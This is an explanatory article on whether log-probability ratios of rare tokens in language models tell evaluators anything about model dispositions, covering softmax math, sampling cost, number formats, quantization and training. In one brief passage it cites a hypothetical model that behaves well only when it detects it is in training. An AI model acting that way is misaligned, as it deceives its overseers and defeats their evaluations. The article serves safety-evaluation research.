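# Can low-probability token ratios be trusted as evidence about model dispositions?

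## Logits, probabilities and what a ratio in the tail could show

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. To write a sentence, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A handful of tokens usually have almost all of the probability, but the network also computes the tiny probabilities of tens of thousands of others in the same pass.

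Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour sometimes look at the probabilities of words the model is very unlikely to produce. Suppose that at some point in an answer a model gives a harmful word a probability of one in nine million, and a harmless alternative one in 36 million. In an ordinary test, the model will almost certainly produce neither word, but the harmful one is still four times as likely. Whether that ratio is a sign of what the model is inclined to do depends first on where the two probabilities come from.

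### From a context to a probability

Most current language models are transformers, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) specifies in exact pseudocode. A GPT-type model turns each token of the context (the text so far) into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The stack's output at the last position is a single vector, called the hidden state. The context can affect the choice of the next token only through this vector.

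The unembedding matrix does the rest. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the inner product of that row with the hidden state is the token's logit, its raw score. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so every step yields 50,257 logits. They can be negative and they add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function makes probabilities of them by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. With z(i) for the logit of token i:

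p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(z(j)) over every token j in the vocabulary.

An exponential is never zero, which is why even an absurd continuation gets some probability. Taking natural logarithms gives log p(i) = z(i) − log Z. A token's log-probability is therefore its logit minus a constant, log Z, that all tokens in that context share. Call this constant the normaliser. For two tokens A and B it drops out:

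p(A) / p(B) = exp(z(A)) / exp(z(B)) = exp(z(A) − z(B)).

The logarithm of this ratio, the log-ratio, is the difference between the two logits. A single logit means nothing on its own, because adding 5 to every logit would leave every probability unchanged. Such a shift also leaves the difference between two logits unchanged. Nor does the log-ratio depend on the logits of other tokens. If only the logit of the model's most likely token rises, A and B both become less probable, but their ratio stays the same. The log-ratio is also the inner product of the hidden state with the difference between A's and B's rows of the unembedding matrix, so it measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction of that difference.

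### Tokens A and B

Take a context in which the normaliser is 20, token A has a logit of 4.0 and token B a logit of 2.6.

| Token | Logit | Log-probability | Probability | About one draw in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | −16.0 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million |
| B | 2.6 | −17.4 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 36 million |

The log-ratio is 1.4, so the ratio is exp(1.4), about 4. Both tokens are in the tail, which here means tokens with a probability below about 1 in 10,000 in the given context. The deep tail starts at about 1 in 100 million, and B's probability is not far above that.

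The ratio of 4 predicts that when the model emits one of these two tokens at this point, it will be A about four times in five. The model emits one of them only about once in seven million draws, so this prediction is hard to test by sampling. Two tokens with probabilities of 40% and 10% have the same ratio, but their prediction is easy to test.

The ratio also depends on a setting called temperature. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) writes the softmax with every logit divided by a number T, normally 1. The ratio then becomes exp((z(A) − z(B)) / T). For A and B, it is about 4 at T = 1, 2 at T = 2, and about 16 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, even though both probabilities fall to zero because the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary takes all the probability. Temperature never changes which of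 two tokens is likelier, but it does change by how much, so a tail ratio quoted without its temperature is incomplete. The separate probabilities of A and B at T = 2 can't be calculated from the table, because they depend on all the other logits.

### Why counting does not work

The obvious way to measure a ratio of probabilities is to draw many tokens from the same context and count. In N independent draws A turns up about N × p(A) times, and a count of n typically strays from its average by about the square root of n, a relative error of 1/√n. For the ratio of two counts, n(A) and n(B), the errors combine:

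relative standard error ≈ √(1/n(A) + 1/n(B)).

(The two counts are very slightly dependent, since a draw that gives A cannot give B, but to first order this changes nothing.)

With a million draws, the expected counts are 0.11 for A and 0.03 for B, and 87% of the time neither token appears. A hundred million draws give about eleven As and three Bs, and the estimated ratio has a relative error of 67%. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 4.5 billion draws. Most of the error comes from the rarer token, B, so each further unit of log-probability that B loses nearly triples the number of draws needed.

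*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains that when an output's probability is well below 1/n, its average over n samples is almost always zero, so sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Someone with access to the log-probabilities does not need to estimate the ratio by counting samples. A single run of the network gives log-probabilities of −16.0 and −17.4 for the two tokens, and their difference, 1.4, is the log of the ratio. This calculation has rounding error but no sampling error, and it works even when the tokens are too rare to count in samples.

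### Who wants such numbers

Evaluators want evidence from low-probability tokens because they worry about behaviour too rare to show up in their tests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples, while a deployed model might process billions of queries a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers agents, which are models that act through software tools, running for more than a billion users at once. A failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run would then happen many times, but observing it once in testing would take about a billion runs.

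There is some evidence that models which look safe still put a small probability on harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, none worded to trick the model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The exact percentages deserve some caution because another model judged the answers. If that judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag about 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

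Wu and Hilton add a reason that depends less on volume, which is that conditions can shift between training and use, so something extremely rare in training may be common in use. Their hardest case is a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when it is. An evaluator could try to catch such a model by estimating the probability of a catastrophic act over a very wide range of inputs.

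An output can be "rare" in two senses here. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the model is deterministic and the inputs vary at random, so an output is rare if few of the inputs produce it. Yang and colleagues fix the prompt and let the output vary. The A and B example is of this second kind, since its context is fixed and the token is drawn at random.

Most of this research tries to estimate the probability of a whole event, and it treats plain sampling as hopeless at the probabilities of interest, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep sampling from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in the failure. Reading two log-probabilities takes almost no compute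 by comparison, which is most of its appeal. The saving would be worthwhile if those two numbers were evidence about the probability of the whole event.

### What a disposition is

Evaluators want to know about a model's dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways across a class of circumstances, including ones not yet met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains that an object need not do anything to have a disposition. The standard example is fragility: a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. This is a point in favour of reading token ratios. If a model can have a disposition that it never displays, it is reasonable to look for that disposition in the model's internal numbers, much as an engineer might judge a glass's fragility from its structure without breaking it.

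By the simplest definition, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break if someone struck it. Philosophers have found counterexamples in both directions. A fragile glass in good packing would survive the blow, because the packing masks its fragility. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if a man nearby tore up every styrofoam dish he heard being struck. Language models have close counterparts to both cases. A sampling program that discards all unlikely tokens works like the packing, because it keeps A and B from ever appearing without changing their logits. And a model prompted to print an insult will print one, but this is poor evidence that it is disposed to be hostile.

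The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have an account of dispositions that fits language models rather well. They hold that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is struck. A single output therefore neither proves a disposition nor rules one out. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a model with a slight bias towards red. Offered $100 in a red pot or $101 in a blue one, it picks red and loses a dollar. Offered $100 in red or $200 in blue, it picks blue, and anyone who saw only that choice would conclude that it had no bias. The researchers call systematic tendencies of this kind "propensities". They estimate a propensity from many such choices, then check whether the estimate predicts behaviour on held-out tasks.

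The log-ratio of A and B describes only one context. On the proportion account, that context is one case from a very large class, and it may be unusual. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A known weakness of the proportion account is that somebody has to decide which cases count and how much. For a language model, that means choosing a set of prompts, and a different choice may well give a different disposition.

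### Reproducible, informative, predictive

"Can this ratio be trusted?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

A ratio is reproducible if it stays the same when the same model runs with different hardware, software or number formats. Some ratios don't meet even this standard. For example, if two tokens have logits of 2.61 and 2.60, a small rounding error could swap their order. Swapping A and B, whose logits differ by 1.4, would take a much larger error.

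A ratio is informative if it varies systematically with the model's training or with the prompt. Hinton and colleagues make the classic case that tiny probabilities can be informative. An image classifier might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. These ratios show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. They also trained a small network to imitate a large one's probabilities, using no images of 3s. After they corrected one bias setting for the missing digit, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could have learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. However, the information came from a great many images at once, in a task with ten possible answers, so the result does not establish that one ratio between two of 50,000 tokens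 carries much information.

In the same paper, Hinton and colleagues warn that training hardly constrains very negative logits, so they could be mostly noise. Whether the noise or the knowledge in these logits has the larger effect is, they say, an empirical question. For example, two models could be trained on identical data from different random starting points, and one might make A four times as likely as B while the other makes B four times as likely as A. Each model would reproduce its own ratio exactly on every machine, but the order of A and B would reflect the random start rather than anything the data taught.

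A ratio is predictive if it forecasts what the model does when it generates freely. Within a single context this holds by construction, because a program that samples at temperature 1 and discards no tokens will emit about four As for every B, given enough billions of draws. But evaluators rarely care about one token in one context; they care about a behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how readily models give out instructions for dangerous chemicals. One of their measures was the probability of a single fixed sentence containing the instructions, which can be computed in one pass through the network. Jones and colleagues note that this measure may not reflect the real likelihood of a useful answer, since a model can give the same instructions in many other sentences. One query could make the fixed sentence four times as probable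 as a second query does, even though the second more often elicits the instructions in other words.

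## How rounding, quantization and serving software change the ratio

In theory, the log-ratio of tokens A and B is exactly 1.4. The computed ratio can differ because computers store numbers with limited digits, add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, and often process the results further before anyone sees them. For most models the changes are modest, and they are no worse for rare tokens than for common ones. But a few careless steps at the end of the calculation can completely erase the probabilities of rare tokens.

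### The grid of representable numbers

Computers store logits as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two, with a number between 1 and 2 multiplied by a power of two. Each format has a fixed number of bits for the fractional part, so representable numbers are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the spacing doubles at every power of two.

FP32 is the 32-bit floating-point format. Language models usually run in one of two 16-bit formats, FP16 or BF16. BF16 has more exponent bits and fewer fraction bits than FP16, so it covers a much wider range of values in coarser steps. FP8 has two versions, E4M3 and E5M2, named for their numbers of exponent and fraction bits.

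| Format | Fraction bits | Step between 1 and 2 | Step between 2 and 4 | Step between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000024 | 0.0000019 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0020 | 0.016 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |

Rounding moves a logit by at most half a step, so rounding two logits from the same range changes their log-ratio by at most one step. For BF16 logits between 16 and 32, a step is 0.125, so the ratio can be off by up to 13% (exp(0.125) is 1.13). For logits between 2 and 4, it can be off by up to 1.6%.

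In the example, A's logit of 4.0 is already a BF16 number, but B's 2.6 rounds to 2.59375. The log-ratio becomes 1.40625, and the ratio goes from 4.06 to 4.08. Adding 20 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves every probability unchanged, but it makes the error in the log-ratio four times as large. A's logit is now exactly 24.0, B's 22.6 rounds to 22.625, and the ratio comes out as 3.96. The storage error therefore depends on the size of the logit, not the rarity of the token. In the original example, rare tokens are even stored more precisely than common ones. The normaliser there is 20, so a token with most of the probability must have a logit close to 20, where BF16 numbers are eight times further apart than they are near 2.6.

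Coarse rounding also produces ties. BF16 has only 128 numbers from 2 up to 4. If 5,000 tokens have logits in that range, about 40 of them share each number on average. Any two tokens that share a number have a probability ratio of exactly 1, though their unrounded logits may differ by up to about 0.016. Likely tokens can tie too. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the small model TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 school maths problems in BF16 and again in FP16, always choosing the most likely token. The two outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the top two tokens had exactly the same BF16 logit at the step the researchers measured.

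### Reading the number format from 20 log-probabilities

Someone who queries a model over the internet usually doesn't know what format its logits are in. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, describes how to work it out from a single response if the interface returns the log-probabilities of 20 tokens.

Serving software usually subtracts the normaliser from the logits in FP32, so the resulting log-probabilities no longer look like BF16 numbers. Adding the right normaliser back would return all 20 of them to BF16 values. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so the first logit can have at most 65,536 values, and each implies one candidate for the normaliser. The program adds each candidate to the other 19 log-probabilities and rejects it unless every sum is within 0.00001 of a BF16 number. If a candidate passes, the logits fit the format. The program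 tries the coarsest format first, then finer ones, and reports FP32 if none fits. Accidental matches are very unlikely because a BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being an E5M2 number, so the chance that all 20 are is about 1 in 10³⁰.

To validate the method, Zhang and colleagues rounded the logits of an open model, GPT-Neo-125M, to known formats and tried to recover the format on 100 prompts. The main failure was that the program misidentified one FP8 format, E4M3, as the other, E5M2, in 11% of cases. This happened because a wrong normaliser sometimes shifts the logits to larger values that happen to fit E5M2's coarser grid.

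They then ran the program on commercial models. It classified the logits of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as FP32 on every prompt. It classified them as BF16 on 97% of prompts for GPT-4o, 98% for GPT-4.1 nano, and 100% for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The BF16 results are more convincing than the FP32 ones, because any FP32 arithmetic on the logits before the softmax, such as a penalty or a rescaling, would hide a BF16 grid and make the program report FP32. The format of the logits also doesn't establish which format the rest of the model runs in.

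A BF16 result limits the log-ratio of two tail tokens to certain values. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two tokens have log-probabilities of −1.012399 and −2.371774, which differ by exactly 1.359375, or 87/64. The digits after the first two or three decimal places carry no information about the model.

### Errors from earlier layers

Rounding happens many times before the model produces logits, and its effect depends on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078, the next BF16 number above 1. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, their sum rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 also leaves 1.

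A graphics processor (GPU) splits its sums among many parallel units. The order of addition can depend on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the model, and how many requests the server handles in one batch. So one user's request can slightly change the logits in another user's answer.

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the machine instructions that GPUs execute. Most operations already do their internal arithmetic in FP32. Numerical instability arises mainly when an operation writes its result to memory in 16 bits for the next one to read. Adding numbers in a different order changes the FP32 result only slightly, but if that change crosses a rounding boundary, the stored value shifts by a full 16-bit step.

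The log-ratio is the inner product (u(A) − u(B)) · h, where h is the hidden state and u(A) and u(B) are the two tokens' rows of the unembedding matrix. If rounding turns the exact h into h + d, then

error in the log-ratio = (u(A) − u(B)) · d.

The inherited error depends on the length of the vector u(A) − u(B) and the component of d along it. Neither token's probability appears here, so rarity by itself doesn't make the error larger. If the components of d are independent errors of typical size s, the log-ratio is typically off by s times the length of u(A) − u(B).

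Zhu and colleagues measured the size of d by comparing runs in several formats with an FP32 run on the same text. For the open model Qwen3-14B, the mean squared error per component was 0.0013 in BF16, 0.000026 in FP16 and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in FP32. Taking square roots gives s = 0.036, 0.005 and 0.000013. If u(A) − u(B) had a length of 1, the ratio would typically be off by about 4% in BF16, 0.5% in FP16 and 0.001% in FP32. The other four models they tested had similar or somewhat larger BF16 errors.

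Du and colleagues measured directly how much TinyLlama's final hidden state and logits differ between BF16 and FP16. The hidden state changed by a vector of length 0.92, and the 32,000 logits by a vector of length 4.63. Dividing 4.63 by the square root of 32,000 gives a typical change of 0.026 per logit, and the difference between two logits typically changes by about √2 times that, or 0.037. This average mainly reflects rare tokens, because probabilities add up to 1, so at most 10,000 tokens can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, and normally far fewer do. A change of 0.037 would move the ratio of A and B from 4.06 to about 3.9 or 4.2. The change would have to be 38 times larger than is typical to reverse the order of the two tokens.

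The √2 assumes that the errors in different logits are independent, but Du and colleagues say they are not. Errors common to all logits cancel out of the log-ratio, while errors in opposite directions add up. So 0.037 is a rough estimate, and the error for a particular pair of tokens can be smaller or larger.

### Does a 32-bit output layer help?

There is some evidence that much of the error arises in the output layer, where the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a model of that name, says that during reinforcement learning, the program that generated answers and the program used for training gave noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens. The developers checked the model layer by layer, traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer, and made the two programs agree again by running that layer in FP32.

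Du and colleagues recomputed the output layer in FP32 only when the top two tokens were nearly tied. This raised the share of maths problems with identical BF16 and FP16 outputs from 41% to 63%. But the benefit disappeared once the server handled eight or more requests together.

Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, traced the whole discrepancy between an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210 running the same models to the hidden state, before the output layer. When they recomputed the AMD output layer in FP32 and rounded the logits to BF16, the logits were exactly the same as before.

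These results may be compatible. An FP32 output layer can leave the logits unrounded, which removes ties and the coarse steps between 16 and 32, but it can't correct errors already in the hidden state. It is still useful for measuring tail ratios, because it removes almost all of the storage error and takes little extra computation, as it involves only one matrix multiplication.

### How much log-probabilities vary in practice

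Commercial APIs show this variation. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks. The log-probability of each possible first token fluctuated around an average.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined how such variation depends on a token's probability. The researchers gave ten exam questions to four BF16 models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, running each question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU and a Huawei accelerator. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

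The smaller variation in probabilities near 0 does not make ratios in the tail more reliable. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in the logits at every level of probability, including near 0, but the softmax turns the same logit change into a smaller probability change there. If a token's logit rises by a small amount δ, its probability p rises by about p(1 − p)δ. With δ = 0.05, a 50% token gains 1.25 percentage points, while A's probability rises by about six billionths. A's relative change is larger, at 5% against 2.5%, and a ratio depends on relative changes. Fu and colleagues recorded only the ten most likely tokens at each step, so their data include many small probabilities but probably little of the deep tail.

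Fuadi and colleagues compared complete sets of logits, so their results are the most direct evidence about the tail. Their mean squared differences put a limit on the change in log-ratios. Over randomly chosen pairs of tokens, the root-mean-square (RMS) change in the log-ratio is at most √2 times the RMS change in a logit, and it is smaller if part of the change is a shift common to all logits.

| Model | Logits identical on both GPUs | RMS difference per logit | RMS difference per log-ratio, at most | Same as a factor of |
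|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5.6% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 1.19 |
| OLMoE | 14.2% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| Jais 8B | 9.3% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 2.13 |

For three of these models, A would remain about four times as likely as B after a change of GPU vendor. For Jais, a ratio of 4 on one machine could plausibly be 2 or 8 on the other. A common shift can't fully explain the Jais result, because such shifts don't affect probability distributions, and the difference between Jais's two distributions was also over 30 times Llama's. No single error bar applies to every model, so an evaluator has to measure the variation for the model in question.

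Raising the precision on one machine doesn't always bring its logits closer to another machine's. Running the AMD machine in FP32 reduced the logit differences for Jais and Llama but increased them for OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. The latter two are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Higher precision occasionally makes the router send a token to different sub-networks than in the BF16 run. When both machines ran OLMoE in FP32, 98.4% of its responses were identical, compared with 34% in BF16.

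Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On a set of maths problems, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave its top token had a standard deviation across the A100 configurations of about 0.005 in BF16, 0.0007 in FP16 and nearly zero in FP32. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the 12 combinations failed to produce identical text on 99.6% of the problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. After two runs diverge, their ratios are conditioned on different text, so comparing them would confuse the effect of rounding with the effect of the changed context.

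Errors also add up over a whole answer. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so measuring the probability of one fixed sentence, as Jones and colleagues did, adds up the errors of every token in it. If the log-probability of each of 100 tokens is off by 0.04 in a random direction, the total is typically off by 0.4, which changes the sentence's probability by a factor of 1.5. If all the errors are in the same direction, the total is off by 4, a factor of 55. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compares the probabilities that a training program and a generating program assign to the same full responses. In BF16 the mismatch grew as responses got longer, and in FP16 it was about 24 times smaller.

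### Quantized models

Quantization changes a model's weights once, before the model answers anything, so its effect differs from run-to-run noise. The quantized model's ratios are as consistent as the original's, so detecting the error requires a comparison with the unquantized model rather than repeated measurements.

Rounding changes a typical weight by up to about 0.4% in BF16 and 6% in the E4M3 version of FP8. A common 4-bit format has only one fraction bit and changes weights by up to 20%, though groups of weights share a scaling factor that keeps them in a suitable range. If quantization also changes the two tokens' rows by e(A) and e(B), this adds (e(A) − e(B)) · h to the error the log-ratio already has through d. This added error also doesn't depend on the tokens' probabilities.

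Zhu and colleagues point out that quantizing only the weights adds no rounding while the model runs, whereas quantizing the intermediate values does. When Du and colleagues quantized intermediate values by using FP8 in every large matrix multiplication, most of the error came from the layers before the output, and recomputing the output layer in FP32 raised agreement by only one percentage point.

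*ReQAT* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how 4-bit quantization changes the probabilities of unlikely tokens. It compared a model whose weights, intermediate values and memory of earlier tokens were stored in 4 bits with the BF16 version over many steps of mathematical reasoning. At steps where the BF16 model was confident, the 4-bit model nearly always had the same top token, but the total probability of all the other tokens was substantially higher. Using the BF16 model for those steps recovered much of the accuracy lost to quantization, probably because the 4-bit model could no longer pick wrong digits and operators there by accident.

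So a token's log-probability in a 4-bit model is a poor estimate of its log-probability in the original. The effect on the log-ratio is less clear, because the total tail probability could rise in two ways. The top token's logit may fall, which leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. Or each tail logit may receive its own random error, which would distort the ratios. Random errors with a standard deviation of 1 would raise the average tail probability by 65%, because exponentials magnify upward errors more than they shrink downward ones. Lee and colleagues' total is compatible with both explanations, so an evaluator with only a 4-bit copy of a model shouldn't assume that its tail ratios match those of the full version.

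### Steps that erase the tail

The errors so far blur a ratio. Some common programming choices destroy it, and here rarity matters a great deal.

Storing probabilities in FP16 can change the ratio from 4 to infinity. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything below half of that, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, rounds to zero. B's probability of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ therefore becomes zero, while A's is stored as 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Some hardware settings also replace the very smallest FP16 numbers with zero, so everything below about 6 × 10⁻⁵ becomes zero, including A's probability. BF16 covers nearly the same range as FP32, so it keeps both probabilities, each to within 0.4%.

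BF16 is a worse choice for storing log-probabilities, because their magnitude grows as tokens get rarer, and BF16's rounding steps grow with it. B's −17.4 rounds to −17.375 because the steps in that range are 0.125, and this makes the ratio 3.96. Beyond −32 the steps are 0.25, and one step changes the ratio by 28%. The safe procedure is to convert the logits to FP32 and compute log-probabilities from them without computing probabilities first. Better still, an evaluator with access to the logits can subtract one token's logit from the other's to get the log of the ratio.

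Programmers often add a small constant to probabilities before taking logarithms, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is harmless for likely tokens, but it makes all tokens much rarer than the constant look almost equally likely. Adding 10⁻⁸ reduces the ratio of A to B from 4.06 to 3.2, and adding 10⁻⁶ reduces it to 1.08.

Interfaces that return log-probabilities usually give only those of the most likely tokens, typically between 5 and 20. When a model is very confident, the 20th token may be in the tail, so some tail ratios are visible, but most are not. Chauvin and colleagues fill in a missing token with the lowest value in the same response, since its true value can't be higher. This is sensible for detecting changes in a model but misleading for a ratio. If A is the last token on the list and B is missing, the filled-in ratio of A to B is 1, when the true ratio could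 be anything from 1 upward. Averaging only the responses in which a token appears is no better, because a borderline token appears mainly when its log-probability is unusually high.

Finally, some serving software reports log-probabilities after altering the logits. A repetition penalty, for example, lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If it lowers A's logit by 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged, the ratio drops from 4.06 to 2.5. A mask that forbids a token sets its probability to zero. An evaluator who doesn't know the server's settings can't separate their effects from the model's own probabilities.

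### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the amount by which a log-ratio varies when nothing about the model or the prompt has changed. A difference smaller than this can't count as evidence. To measure the noise floor, an evaluator runs the model repeatedly on exactly the same tokens and records the difference between the two log-probabilities each time. Both log-probabilities must come from the same run so that any variation in the normaliser cancels.

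Repeating the run on one machine may not show how much rounding affects the ratio. When Du and colleagues processed one request at a time, every repeat in BF16 gave exactly the same output, yet BF16 and FP16 disagreed on 59% of the maths problems. The standard deviation across repeats would have been zero despite that disagreement. The runs should vary the conditions under which the ratio is supposed to hold, such as the other requests in the batch, the number and type of GPUs, and the number format. At least one run should use FP32 throughout. Averaging many BF16 runs removes the part of the error that changes from run to run but leaves any rounding error they all share.

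More runs give a more precise estimate of the noise floor. Fu and colleagues give the standard error of a standard deviation σ estimated from N runs as roughly σ / √(2(N − 1)), which is 10% of σ for their 50 runs and 24% for 10 runs.

Chauvin and colleagues use a permutation test to decide whether two models differ, and the test works equally well on a single log-ratio. With ten measurements of the log-ratio from each model, the test first computes the difference between the two averages. It then pools all 20 measurements, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and computes the difference again. After many random splits, the p-value is the fraction of splits that give a difference at least as large as the original one. If the p-value is very small, noise is unlikely to explain the original difference.

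Chauvin and colleagues tested this on deliberately altered copies of five open models, using the average change across all the returned tokens. Ten one-token responses per model were enough to detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, was harder to detect. So even slight training changes the log-probabilities enough to measure despite the noise. But the test can't identify the cause of a change, which could be new hardware rather than new weights.

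They also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about two per endpoint per year. A noise floor measured months earlier may therefore come from a different model or machine, so it is safest to measure it in the same session as the ratio.

Suppose the noise floor for A and B is a standard deviation of 0.04. Their log-ratio of 1.4 is 35 times that, so the order of the two tokens is highly reproducible. But if a second model gives 1.45 from a single run, the difference of 0.05 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.057 expected from noise in two single runs. Multiplying the log-ratios by ten would make the difference more visible, but it would also multiply the noise by ten.

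## How far training determines the order of unlikely tokens

A log-ratio of 1.4 that is the same on every machine could still be an accident of training. That depends on how strongly training affects the logits of tokens as unlikely as A and B. Training has only a tiny direct effect on these logits, so the order of the two tokens comes mostly from indirect effects, through weights that the network uses in many contexts.

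### The direct effect of a training example

During pretraining, a program goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the network's weights to make each next token more probable. The quantity it reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the token that actually came next. The derivative of this loss with respect to a token's logit is

p(i) − 1 if token i came next, and p(i) if another token did.

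When A comes next, a training step pushes its logit up by almost exactly the step size. When neither A nor B comes next, the step pushes A's logit down by 0.00000011 times the step size and B's by 0.000000028 times the step size. If logits could move independently, with a step size of 1, it would take over a million examples of the second kind to change the log-ratio by 0.1.

One appearance of A therefore offsets about nine million examples without it. The pushes balance when A's predicted probability equals the share of cases in which A comes next. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri, 2026) states the general result that, at the optimum, every logit equals the logarithm of the token's true probability plus a constant shared by all tokens in the context. So with unlimited text and a flexible enough network, training would determine the order of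 the whole vocabulary, including the rarest tokens. But learning directly that A is four times as likely as B would require at least tens of millions of examples of this exact context, and most contexts longer than a few words occur at most once in the training text.

Errors in the tail also cost very little. Suppose a token's true probability is q = 10⁻⁸ and the model gives it p = 10⁻⁹. The expected cost is

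q ln(q/p) − (q − p) = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ − 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. The second term is there because other tokens receive the missing probability. Giving a 50% token a probability of 40% adds 0.02 nats to the loss, over a million times as much as underestimating one of these rare tokens tenfold. Even underestimating 50,000 of them tenfold would add only 0.0007 nats in total. An excellent loss is therefore compatible with many different orders of the unlikely tokens.

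### What sets the values instead

The network has no separate, adjustable logit for each token in each context. It has one unembedding row per token and uses it everywhere. Suppose a training example in some other context has the hidden state h′. The training step changes A's row in proportion to h′, so A's logit in the present context, with hidden state h, changes too:

change in z(A) = step size × (1 − p′(A)) × (h′ · h) if A came next there,

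and −step size × p′(A) × (h′ · h) if it did not, where p′(A) is A's probability in the other context. Real training also changes the hidden states and uses more elaborate step rules, but the main consequence is the same: A gains here from its appearances in contexts with similar hidden states. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the example of a model that learns that "home" may appear in a context where "house" did. This is the best case for reading a tail ratio. If A has often come up in similar contexts and B seldom has, the ratio summarises that experience, even though neither token ever appeared in this one.

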